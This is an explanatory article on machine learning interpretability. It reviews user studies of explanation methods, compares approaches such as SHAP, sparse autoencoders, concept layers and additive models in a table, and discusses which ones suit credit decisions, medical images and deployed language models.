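Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. BagNet and ProtoPNet helped them more than Grad-CAM in the first task, but Grad-CAM was clearly best in the second when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, participants did no better than guessing with Grad-CAM and only slightly better with BagNet. The built-in designs therefore had no consistent advantage.

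Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance to confirmation bias. However, they had no group without explanations, because people given neither explanations nor names would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The study shows that explanations did not stop people from trusting wrong predictions, but it cannot show that the explanations increased trust.

A faithful explanation can still be hard to use. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, yet on images it had classified correctly, participants picked the predicted class from four heatmaps only 50.4 percent of the time. ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with people's ratings of the same pairs of patches. Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if its accuracy was 6.2 percent higher in low-risk settings, or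 10.9 percent higher in high-risk ones.

The participants were not bird experts, and the researchers greatly simplified the prototype explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity values and asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. This weakens the comparison for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree more than for the two heatmap methods.

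Small, fully interpretable models did better in a different kind of test. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand and to predict how it would change with a different input. Participants found decision trees and logistic regression easier to follow than neural networks, and made more mistakes as the number of operations grew. Being able to follow a model's arithmetic gives people a way to check its answer, but doesn't guarantee that they will notice when the answer is wrong.

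### The approaches side by side

The performance costs in this table come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide.

| Approach | What is exact | What stays opaque | Retraining | Performance cost | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP | SHAP's total, if computed in full | The whole model | No | None | Standard image classifiers (LIME) |
| Gradient maps | Effect of tiny changes | How the layers use the input | No | None | Standard image classifiers |
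| Sparse autoencoder attached to a model | Nothing, unless the error is added back | The error and the layers' computation | No | None if only used for inspection | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Attention weights | Each position's share of an average | What the positions contain | No, if the model has attention | None | 15 billion parameters |
| Class activation mapping | Each region's part of the class score | All earlier layers | Yes | 2 to 3 points of accuracy on two standard networks | ImageNet classifiers |
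| VAE latent dimensions | The decoder's output for a chosen code | Encoder and decoder | Yes | Blurrier output with a heavy penalty | Over a million electrocardiograms |
| Concept layer with a residual | Each concept's part of the score | Earlier layers and the residual | Yes | Slight in small models | 8 billion parameters |
| Sparse attention | Which positions a head reads | Feed-forward layers | Further training | 2 to 4 percent lower probability for the right token | 7 billion parameters |
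| Sparse weights | Which connections exist | What many of them do | Yes | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Additive model | The whole calculation | Nothing, though curves can be hard to judge | Yes, as a new model | Small against boosted trees, larger against the best models | Tables with over 100,000 rows |

### A credit decision, a medical image and a deployed language model

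For credit decisions based on tabular data, the evidence favours an additive model with a few pair terms. The lender can then give a rejected applicant the actual calculation instead of an approximation. The lender should still compare this model with boosted trees and a current foundation model on its own data, because the loss of accuracy varies widely between datasets. *FlagGAM* (2026), which describes a related kind of additive model, warns that its rules can reflect bias in the data and are not causal. A curve that links missed payments to default doesn't show that paying off one debt would make a borrower safer.

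The choice is less clear for an image diagnosis. If doctors can label findings such as bone spurs, a concept layer has the best support because a doctor can correct it, though the developers would need to check for leakage first. An exact map of the last layers can also help find shortcuts. Rudin mentions a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Maps of many images could reveal such a shortcut. The results from HIVE give little reason to expect that a doctor could use these maps to catch individual mistakes, although its participants were not reading medical scans.

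Only post-hoc methods apply to a large language model already in use, because retraining it with sparse attention or a concept layer would produce a different model, whose circuits may not match the original's. The evidence favours simple probes for detecting known problems, such as harmful requests, and ablation for testing whether a suspected part matters. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. A company planning its next model has more options, but in Steerling-8B, the largest of them, the concept module covers only the last step of the computation, as Barbiero's diagram shows.
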